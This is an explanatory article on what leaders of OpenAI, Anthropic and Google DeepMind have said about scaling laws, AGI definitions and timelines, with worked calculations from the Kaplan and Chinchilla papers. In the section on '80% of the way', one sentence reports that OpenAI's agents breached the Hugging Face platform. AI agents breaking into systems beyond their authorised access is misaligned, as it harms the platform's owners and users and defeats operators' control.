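# What the leaders and safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said about scaling and near-term AGI

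## What exactly is claimed when a lab says that scaling will continue?

Scaling means making AI models more capable by using more computation, normally with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more text to learn from. It has been the main strategy of the companies behind large language models since about 2020. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that it will keep working. Some of them expect that within a few years it will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

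- OpenAI, which dates from 2015, makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Jakub Pachocki its chief scientist. Ilya Sutskever, who held Pachocki's post before him, left in 2024 to start his own company.
- Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei its president. Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan are co-founders.
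- Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis runs it, and his co-founder Shane Legg is its chief AGI scientist.

"Scaling will continue" sounds like one prediction. It usually contains several, and the evidence behind them varies a great deal in quality.

### Three ways to spend compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A developer can use it in three ways.

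Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the computation this takes by counting two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

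Post-training is all the later training that turns this text predictor into a useful system. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score.

Inference means running the finished model, and inference scaling means letting it use more compute on each question, by writing out longer reasoning or making many attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports the effect on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The model o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% when its answer was the most common one out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. But inference costs recur with every query, whereas the developer pays for training once, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026)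 points out.

All three use the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a trade-off among them that favoured the other two over pretraining in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. A leader who says that more compute keeps improving models may mean any of the three, and good results from one are weak evidence about the others.

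### What the scaling laws predict

The original evidence concerns pretraining only. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI and Dario Amodei among them, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (OpenAI also calls this log-perplexity). Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. They found that the loss follows a power law in model size N, in data D and in compute C, as long as the other ingredients are not in short supply:

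L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are constants from the fit. They depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79. Halving the loss takes roughly a million (2^20) times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about model size and data, where each doubling reduces the loss by only a few percent. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite the curve because it is very regular and very flat.

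It also cannot go on for ever, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study of more than 400 models, put a floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, which is the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added because the model has a finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added because it was trained on a finite amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

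To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute but was too big for its training data, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. If Chinchilla had ten times the compute, with the increase split evenly between size and data, its loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.86. That is less than 4% of the total loss, compared with 11% under the older law (the two studies used different text, so the totals are not exactly comparable), but it is 29% of the loss that training can remove.

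The two teams also gave conflicting advice. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the difference to the earlier team's training schedule, which was the same length for every model and so understated how well short runs could do. Although the curve was smooth, the field spent two years building models that were too large for their training data before anyone noticed the problem.

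### Five claims in one sentence

Public statements about scaling tend to run together five claims:

1. Prediction error falls predictably as models, data and compute grow.
2. Useful abilities follow as the error falls.
3. Known methods are enough to reach AGI, with no major new idea. This is the scaling hypothesis.
4. AGI will arrive this way within a few years.
5. The spending is worth it.

One can accept any of these and reject the one below it.

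The fall in prediction error has the best support, though "law" is a strong word for it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, calls the laws "not literally a law, but an observation", according to Frontier Voices' *Scaling Laws*, a web page that collects such positions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of them, but when it is fitted to small runs and applied to large ones, it does worse the wider the gap in compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own equations must break down around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, because the loss they predict from compute drops below the lowest loss that much text could allow.

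Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss brings useful abilities, and called the question important to investigate. Loss is an average over every token in a test set, including many commas and common words, so it can fall slowly while a particular skill improves sharply. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. Gradual improvement on one measure can therefore appear as a sudden jump on another, which is one reason researchers still argue over whether "emergent" abilities are real or a product of how the test is scored. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* argues that such abilities do come as a surprise, because GPT-3 had abilities that nobody had predicted and that its perplexity did not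 measure.

There is decent evidence that lower loss goes with greater ability. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But nobody has a table that shows in advance which abilities come with which loss. Pachocki, who regards this loss as the best single measure of a model's intelligence, concedes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

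Scaling could keep producing useful abilities and still not be enough for AGI. In Frontier Voices' summary, Hassabis, for example, considers the scaling laws to be "going very well", but also notes that current systems cannot learn continuously or come up with truly original hypotheses, and he suspects that AGI needs one or two more major innovations. These views are consistent, because a model can get steadily better at everything its training rewards without acquiring an ability that the training never requires.

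Even if scaling is enough to reach AGI, that doesn't tell us when it will happen. Under the 2020 law, ignoring the floor, halving the loss takes a million times more compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts the growth of training compute for leading models at four to five times a year, so that increase would take nine or ten years. The same paper gives a figure for better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Including those gains shortens the wait to between four and seven years. But nobody knows whether AGI requires halving today's loss or a much smaller or larger reduction. Supply also limits growth in compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a model a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times the computing capacity every year, which he considers unrealistic. And if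 somebody has the missing idea next year, a predicted date could turn out right even though scaling alone was not enough.

Whether the spending is worth it depends on who gets the return. If algorithms improve as fast as that estimate suggests, a rival can match this year's model next year with between a sixth and a half of the compute. An investor could therefore be right about AGI and still lose money. A company could also recover its spending by selling coding tools that fall well short of AGI. The largest budget doesn't reliably produce the best model, either. Transformer notes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors.

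### Were the reasoning models more scaling, or a new idea?

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, a model that learns through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before it answers. o1 scored 74% on AIME problems, where the company's earlier GPT-4o had scored 12%. Whether the scaling hypothesis's claim of "no major innovation needed" held depends on whether that gain came from more scaling or required a new idea.

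OpenAI's own charts show accuracy rising smoothly as the company put more compute into reinforcement learning, and rising again as the model spent longer on each problem, with compute on a logarithmic axis in both cases. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, calls this a second kind of scaling law, in which more inference compute leads to better decisions, just as more training compute led to better predictions under the first. OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as "two complementary paradigms", both to be scaled, when it announced GPT-4.5. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also treats inference compute as an "axis of scale", and Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its own reasoning model so that scores would keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute over many thousands of steps.

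The parts were also old. Stanford's CS224R lecture slides (2026) trace them through poker and Go programs of 2017 that searched ahead before each move, then chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, where a user gets a model to write out its steps, and majority voting over many answers.

But the same slides show why the parts had not been enough. Taking a vote among repeated answers raised Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics benchmark, but the gains ran out before 100 attempts. Researchers still had to find a way to train a language model so that longer thinking kept improving its results. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, the notes to an interview with three of o1's developers, describes the combination of language models with this sort of reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories, which suggests that the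 advance was more than a routine increase in budget. OpenAI said when it released o1 that the constraints on scaling the new approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

More importantly, the gain does not appear on the old curve. Neither the 2020 formulas nor the 2022 one has a term for thinking time. Pachocki acknowledges, in remarks quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, based on pretraining figures that OpenAI has since published, that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

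Pachocki answers that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities that pretraining has already created. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* mentions a paper consistent with this view, in which reasoning training seemed to add no new capabilities and only helped models apply existing ones more efficiently. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* treats the size of reinforcement learning's contribution as an open question, and adds that post-training scales less uniformly than pretraining. Even if the elicitation view is right and pretraining creates the underlying abilities, it remains unclear which stage of training produces the method for using them.

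Whether the claim was right depends on what the speaker meant by "known methods". Someone who said in 2023 that larger pretraining runs and the usual post-training would be enough was wrong about the next two years, at least at OpenAI, while someone who meant any general method that turns compute into ability, including reinforcement learning, was right. The broader claim is easier to defend but weaker, because almost any future advance will recognisably build on earlier methods, and supporters of the claim can call it known after the fact. The date of a statement also matters. By 2026 reinforcement learning on reasoning is itself a known method, so a speaker who uses the same words is claiming less than in 2023.

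### What counts as AGI

"AGI by 2028" means little until the speaker has said what AGI is, and the three laboratories aim at different things.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019, and he noted that it mattered commercially because OpenAI was licensing only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. Taken literally, the definition is very demanding, since it covers nursing and construction as well as programming.

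OpenAI and its leaders have also used yardsticks other than the Charter. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported on an internal five-tier scale, which Fortune (2024) noted could make the company's progress look more systematic than it was. The blog Tech Trenches lists later changes, including a reported contract with Microsoft that tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, and Altman's remark to CNBC in August 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term". According to The Decoder, Pachocki told *Nature* that a model that delivers commercial results and does research autonomously comes closest to his own idea of AGI. OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles, as Euronews (2026) describes it, refers to society coming to terms with "each successive level of AI capability", which suggests a series of steps more than a single endpoint.

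Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that is more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields and can work autonomously. This is a far higher intellectual standard than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which compares AI with ordinary workers. But the definition does not require the system to perform most of the economy's work, so a laboratory could meet it with software alone.

Google DeepMind's researchers have mostly declined to name a single threshold for AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), co-written by Legg, grades systems by performance, generality and autonomy. It judges them by what they can do, regardless of how they work, and defines stages on the way to AGI rather than an endpoint. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, says there is still no clear framework for measuring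 progress and proposes comparing systems with people across the range of human cognitive abilities.

Suppose that in 2028 a system outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works alone for weeks, but most paid work still needs human hands or a human presence. Anthropic could announce that powerful AI had arrived, while the condition in OpenAI's Charter would remain unmet. DeepMind's researchers would publish a comparison of the system with people on each ability. A forecaster who had said only "AGI by 2028" could call the prediction either right or wrong.

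## What has OpenAI said about scaling and AGI?

According to Altman, OpenAI's leaders believed in scaling before there was much evidence for it. In February 2026, at TreeHacks, a student programming contest at Stanford University, he recalled that the company began with one idea, "scaling deep learning seems to matter", when many researchers thought AGI was a century away. (Deep learning, the method behind all large language models, means training neural networks with many layers.) He said GPT-2, the company's second language model, was the first to make clear that the scaling hypothesis was right. After that, he said, it felt "like we were discovering a new law of physics", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

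He gave that account years after the event, as someone who had succeeded. His public statements since 2024 are more useful as evidence, because his claim keeps changing along with the wording.

### From "deep learning worked" to "we know how to build AGI"

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay published in the same month as the first version of o1, Altman (2024) credited AI's whole advance to deep learning. He wrote that it worked and "got predictably better with scale", so OpenAI put more and more resources into it. He added that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days".

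The essay combines most of the five claims, from predictable progress to an early arrival. It gives a number only for the arrival, and that number is imprecise. Two thousand days from the essay's date is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. Altman also said it might take longer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* reported at the time.

In notes on the essay *The Intelligence Age*, written under the same title, Lockwood takes the essay as indirect support for the idea that scaling laws can predict when language models will meet some definition of AGI. The laws can't predict this, since nobody knows what loss a model would have to reach to be AGI.

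Altman went further in *Reflections* in January 2025, writing that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and had begun to aim beyond it, for superintelligence. He thought the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year.

Altman doesn't mention scaling laws or larger models anywhere in the essay, though both critics and admirers have treated his claim as a promise that bigger training runs would be enough. In the first sentence, he wrote that the company had moved into "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". So the methods he was confident about included reinforcement learning on reasoning, which OpenAI had first released only four months earlier. He also wrote that AI development had taken many twists and turns and that he expected more. He was therefore claiming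 that known methods are enough, counting a very recent one as known, but he didn't say how much of the remaining work is scaling.

Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, while *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it more briefly as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman didn't say which definition he meant.

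Within two weeks, Altman was telling his followers to lower their expectations in response to rumours that OpenAI secretly had superintelligence already, Fortune (2025) reported. The rumours came after the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that the company was close to a breakthrough, because its reasoning models could produce the data for training their own successors.

### Three observations and the case for spending exponentially more

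On 9 February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, the nearest thing OpenAI has to a written economic argument for scaling. He calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and then defines it as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This definition is easier to satisfy than either of the company's earlier ones, because a system can reach human level in many fields without beating people at most paid work or being generally smarter than they are.

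The first observation, as PC Gamer quotes it, is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much as going from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Altman doesn't give a unit for intelligence, but one choice makes the observation follow from the 2020 scaling law. That law has the loss falling as compute to the power −0.050. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

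−ln L = 0.050 × ln C − constant

So if intelligence means minus the logarithm of the loss, every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.115 to it, indefinitely. This no longer holds with the floor that DeepMind's researchers added to the formula in 2022, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69 and each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, with the gains approaching zero. The rule still roughly holds if intelligence is measured using only the part of the loss above the floor. Altman's list also includes inference compute, where the evidence is newer and comes from results such as the o1 charts.

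Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, he gives the example of the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If that took a year and a half, the price fell about 28-fold a year, much faster than his tenfold rule. For comparison, he cites Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months, which is about 1.6-fold a year.

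Price per token is an imperfect measure of what it costs to complete a task, because prices include the seller's margin and a reasoning model may write many times more tokens to answer the same question. A fall in price can also raise or lower revenue for the company that paid to develop the model. If the price drops to a tenth, customers must buy ten times as many tokens to keep revenue level.

Altman's case for investment depends on his remaining observation, that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concluded that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

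The conclusion depends on how much value rises with each step of intelligence. Suppose that a model costing $1 billion creates $5 billion of value, and that each tenfold increase in spending adds one step, in line with the first observation. The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Spending | Steps of intelligence gained | Value if each step adds $5bn | Value if each step doubles it | Value if each step multiplies it by 10 | Value if the steps multiply it by 4, then 16, then 64 |
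|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 500 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 5,000 | 20,480 |

If each step adds a fixed $5 billion of value, even the first increase is a mistake, because it costs another $9 billion. By the last row, the developer has spent a trillion dollars to create $20 billion of value.

The doubling column is more interesting, because there value does grow exponentially with intelligence and the spending still fails. In general, if each step multiplies value by b, and R is spending in billions, then

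V = 5 × b^(log₁₀ R) = 5 × R^(log₁₀ b)

With b = 2 the exponent is 0.30, so value grows far more slowly than spending. Value keeps pace with spending only when b reaches 10. This is why Altman needs the growth in value to be "super-exponential". If the multiplier keeps growing, as in the last column, it must eventually pass 10, and after that each increase in spending yields more value per dollar than the one before.

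So falling prices and reliable scaling laws aren't enough to justify the spending, because someone could accept both and still conclude that the budget in the first row was the sensible one.

Intelligence also has no agreed unit. A different unit can make intelligence rise in proportion to spending, which removes the logarithm from the first observation and makes the last one less steep. The link between spending and value is the same in any unit, and the essay's claim about it is in effect that value grows at least in proportion to spending. That may be true, but nobody has measurements for it comparable to the scaling laws and price lists that support the other two observations. "Socioeconomic value" also includes value to everybody, not just the developer. In the tenfold column, value is always five times spending, so a developer that captured less than a fifth of that value would lose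 money at every level of spending.

Altman put this more simply at TreeHacks a year later, saying that if OpenAI can spend a billion dollars this year to make three billion next year, plenty of investors will want to fund that. Alongside the remark, the Stanford Daily cited a Reuters report that the company expected to burn through roughly $115 billion by 2029.

For the rest of 2025 Altman gave more dates than arguments. In June he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no models could do things that people cannot, according to Fortune (2025). In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's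 *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that GPT-5 showed the first small signs of AI doing new science. He said there was "a chance" GPT-6 would be as big a leap for science as GPT-4 had been for conversation.

These remarks are about useful abilities and when they will come. None of them depends on the source of the improvement being scale.

### Did Altman retreat in 2026?

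He made his most disputed remark in the TreeHacks talk. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes him as saying he would bet that there is another architecture to find that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs".

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were the usual architecture, or basic neural network design, for language until about 2017. They processed text one token at a time, carrying a running summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the tokens in a passage at once. That suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could train much larger models. But longer texts require much more computation, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the number of tokens. A text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Dubach argues that the transformer's worst properties are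 mathematical limits that better data and more compute won't remove, and cites research on this quadratic growth.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued since 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that new architectures were needed, and Altman had mocked him for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus read Altman's remark as a concession. He noted that Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI, but was now telling people to look for a "mega breakthrough" and did not claim to have found one. Marcus also cited Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right" and a delay to Meta's latest model, and concluded that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

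The rest of the talk makes it hard to read Altman as saying that AGI needs a new architecture. He was answering a question about which area of AI research looked as undervalued as OpenAI had in 2016, so he was giving students a tip about where to work. He added that today's models are finally clever enough to help with the search. In the same session he told anyone then in their second year at university, "you will graduate into a world with AGI in it", which means by about the summer of 2028. If he thought AGI needed the new architecture, he was predicting that somebody would discover it, develop it and train it at full size in little more than two years. More likely, he expects AGI to come from roughly the present methods and a better architecture to follow, perhaps with AI's help.

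*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short news item, quotes a Forbes profile in which Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. I don't think we need a big one." Someone can believe this and still bet that a big breakthrough exists. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that, in a later talk at Stanford, Altman said betting against the scaling of large language models "feels quite misguided to me", and complained that a whole generation of researchers had held the field back by being too sure of what scaling couldn't do.

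Marcus does have a case, though he chose the wrong quotation for it. "A lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" is a weaker claim than being confident of knowing how to build AGI. Somebody who still needs many breakthroughs knows the direction and lacks part of the method. Altman also conceded at the later Stanford talk that on very long tasks requiring good judgment, language models "seem much worse than people". The Charter's definition asks for highly autonomous systems, so that is a large part of what remains to be done. By 2026, then, he was still confident that scaling pays and that AGI is near, and had become less definite that the existing recipe is complete. (Sutskever had moved much further from the scaling hypothesis by then.)

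Brockman was more certain. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview from about April 2026, Kantrowitz asked him why OpenAI had stopped offering video generation to concentrate on its GPT models. Brockman replied that there had been a debate about how far text models could go and "we have definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". He said the company had "line of sight" to much better models that year.

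This is close to the pure scaling hypothesis, but Brockman qualified it in two ways later in the conversation. His "text models" include speech and ChatGPT's image generator, which run on the GPT architecture, but not the video model Sora, which has a different design. And when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on one branch, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and explained that limited compute forces a choice, which means OpenAI is making a bet on a question it has not definitively answered.

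Brockman cited as evidence a physics problem that a researcher had worked on for some time and that a model solved in 12 hours. That is impressive and supports the claim that models keep gaining useful abilities, but it gives little indication of whether the same line of models will learn to run a company or manage a five-year project. Brockman was also defending a decision to close a well-known product, which gave him a reason to sound certain.

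### How the quotations drift

On 20 August 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* recirculated his statement, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." The headline calls it a "blunt reality check on the path to superintelligent AI". On that reading, Altman would be flatly denying the scaling hypothesis.

Altman was talking about electricity. He made the remark in January 2024 at a Bloomberg event during the World Economic Forum in Davos, in answer to a question about the energy that AI will need. By "there" he meant enough power for the data centres. The same TechRadar article quotes his next sentence, "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion." If anything, the remark shows that he expected to want a lot of computing.

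Smaller errors of the same kind are common, and they usually make the speaker sound more definite. When Marcus accused Altman of retreating, he quoted Altman's earlier claim as "We now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood", but Altman had written that OpenAI was *confident* it knew. In his headline, Marcus also presents Altman as conceding that AGI needs major breakthroughs, but in the sentence Marcus quotes, Altman is betting that one exists. In January 2025, Fortune reported the "few thousand days" forecast for superintelligence alongside the claims in *Reflections* as if they came from the same essay. The forecast comes from Altman's essay of the previous September, where he called it possible and allowed that it might take longer.

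Each of these quotations is accurate, or nearly so, but leaves out a qualification or what the speaker was talking about. Altman makes this easier because he speaks often and loosely. He has applied "breakthrough" to fusion reactors, network architectures and the medium-sized steps he still expects on the way to AGI. To tell whether OpenAI has changed its mind, a reader needs the sentences before and after the quotation.

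### "80% of the way"

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders had mostly moved from arguing about whether scaling would work to describing how close they were to AGI. In July, Altman said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his claim in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, along with an expert's objection that it was not proved when OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face that month.

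In a TIME interview of 26 August (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was about 80% of the way to AGI, a claim that news reports repeated in September. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a detailed Spanish-language account of the interview, points out that the figure is an internal estimate and that there is no accepted scale for measuring it. In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) interpreted this to mean that OpenAI would declare internally by December that it had achieved AGI.

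Brockman has used the same percentage. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, an item from coverage of the legal fight between Musk and Altman over the company, quotes him explaining that the models are "smart and capable but they're not fully connected to the world", and that society is still working out how to integrate them. His explanation suggests that the remaining 20 percent is mostly deployment. For Altman, the missing part was the ability to invent. He told TIME that he hoped the new model, Astra, would be OpenAI's first to invent things in a way that matters, and that this ability was especially close to what he means by AGI. TIME watched 16 Astra agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem, work on the parts and assemble a possible proof.

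The percentage is also hard to reconcile with Altman's arithmetic. Suppose it measures progress in intelligence, and intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. If the first 80% took four tenfold increases in resources, the last 20% takes one more, which requires nine times the resources the developer has used so far. If the percentage instead measures a share of jobs or abilities, the last 20% could take few additional resources or be out of reach for present methods. Chen's figure conveys confidence, but nobody outside the company can use it to work out a date for AGI.

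Pachocki told TIME that one of OpenAI's research goals is to automate the work of an AI researcher, and he described Astra as the "automated AI research intern" that the company had set as a target for that September. (He has since also published measurements of how OpenAI's models improve with pretraining.) If AI does more of the research, it is easier to defend the claim that known methods are enough, because they only have to produce a system that can find whatever other methods are needed. Altman's remark about the next architecture is consistent with this reasoning, which differs from the hypothesis he says GPT-2 confirmed, that a larger model of the same kind would keep getting better.

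Altman also expressed caution in the same interviews. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported that he told TIME "we clearly had some missteps as a company". In the autumn he told Fortune that successive models were now improving faster and that developers should be willing to slow down when safety falls behind, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Proposals to limit the pace of progress followed in November.

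On 1 December 2026, at Amazon's annual cloud conference, re:Invent, Altman called the pace of progress "astonishing" and said that it had sped up sharply during the year and would speed up again in 2027. Rediff (2026) reported him as saying that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing that humanity knows of in the universe and would help to discover new science. Amazon sells access to OpenAI's models, and the two companies announced an expanded partnership at the conference, with up to $25 million in credits for customers who try the latest cybersecurity model.

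In Rediff's account, he predicted that AI's abilities would improve soon, but did not attribute this to scale or any other method. He also did not mention AGI, though he was speaking a month before the deadline he had given TIME. He forecast that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, which would be hard to prove wrong.

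## What has Anthropic said about scaling and powerful AI?

Dario Amodei says he still believes what he believed about scaling in 2017, when he was at OpenAI and wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He later left with the other founders of Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left because they didn't think OpenAI's leadership was serious about building the technology in the right way.

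### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei still hadn't published the document, and had shown it to only a few people, when he discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Outsiders knew it through his recollections, which are a little hazy about when he wrote it. In 2023 he couldn't remember whether the paper that introduced the transformer had come out yet. In 2026 he said that GPT-1, which is a transformer, had just come out when he wrote the document.

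Amodei got the idea at the Chinese company Baidu, which he joined in 2014 as a newcomer to AI to help build the best speech recognition system it could. He tried the simplest things, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and it kept getting better. He then saw the same pattern in a video game and in robotics. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he told Lex Fridman that he concluded from GPT-1 that language was the place to exploit this pattern, because there are trillions of words to train on.

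The document lists about seven factors that matter. In his 2023 version, Amodei named model size, compute, the quantity and quality of data, the loss function (the score that training tries to improve), "symmetries" and conditioning, plus one he had forgotten. Symmetries concern whether the architecture suits the data, so that an image network, for example, can recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Conditioning concerns whether the training calculations are numerically stable enough for the model to learn.

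He went through the list again with Patel in *Dario Amodei* in February 2026. This time he named compute, quantity of data, quality and breadth of data, length of training and an objective that can "scale to the moon", plus two items about numerical stability. He said that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" don't matter very much, and neither does the feeling that each new problem needs a new method.

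The second list no longer includes architecture, which is the item hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. In 2023 Patel pointed out that scaling up LSTMs would not have produced Claude 2, and asked whether Amodei was underrating the transformer. Amodei replied that LSTMs had kept the model from using information from far back in the text, and that the transformer made that information available. He tends to see better algorithms in general as removing obstacles to the use of compute.

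That is a fair description of the transformer, but it makes the hypothesis as hard to refute as the broad claim that known methods are enough. His expectation that no further invention on that scale is necessary could still prove wrong. In 2023 he thought one might come but would speed things up "probably not by that much", a much smaller gain than the one Altman told students to look for.

Amodei acknowledged to Patel that the hypothesis predicts little. The average loss is predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict", much as a forecaster can know the average weather but not the weather on a particular day. A model may seem to learn addition all at once, but the probability it gives to the right answer can climb for a long time beforehand, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Somebody who tracked that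 probability would have some warning but wouldn't know when the model would learn to add.

He also said in 2023 that the loss curves were starting to bend. He speculated that the last improvements might matter most, because they might separate a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist, but he called the significance hard to assess.

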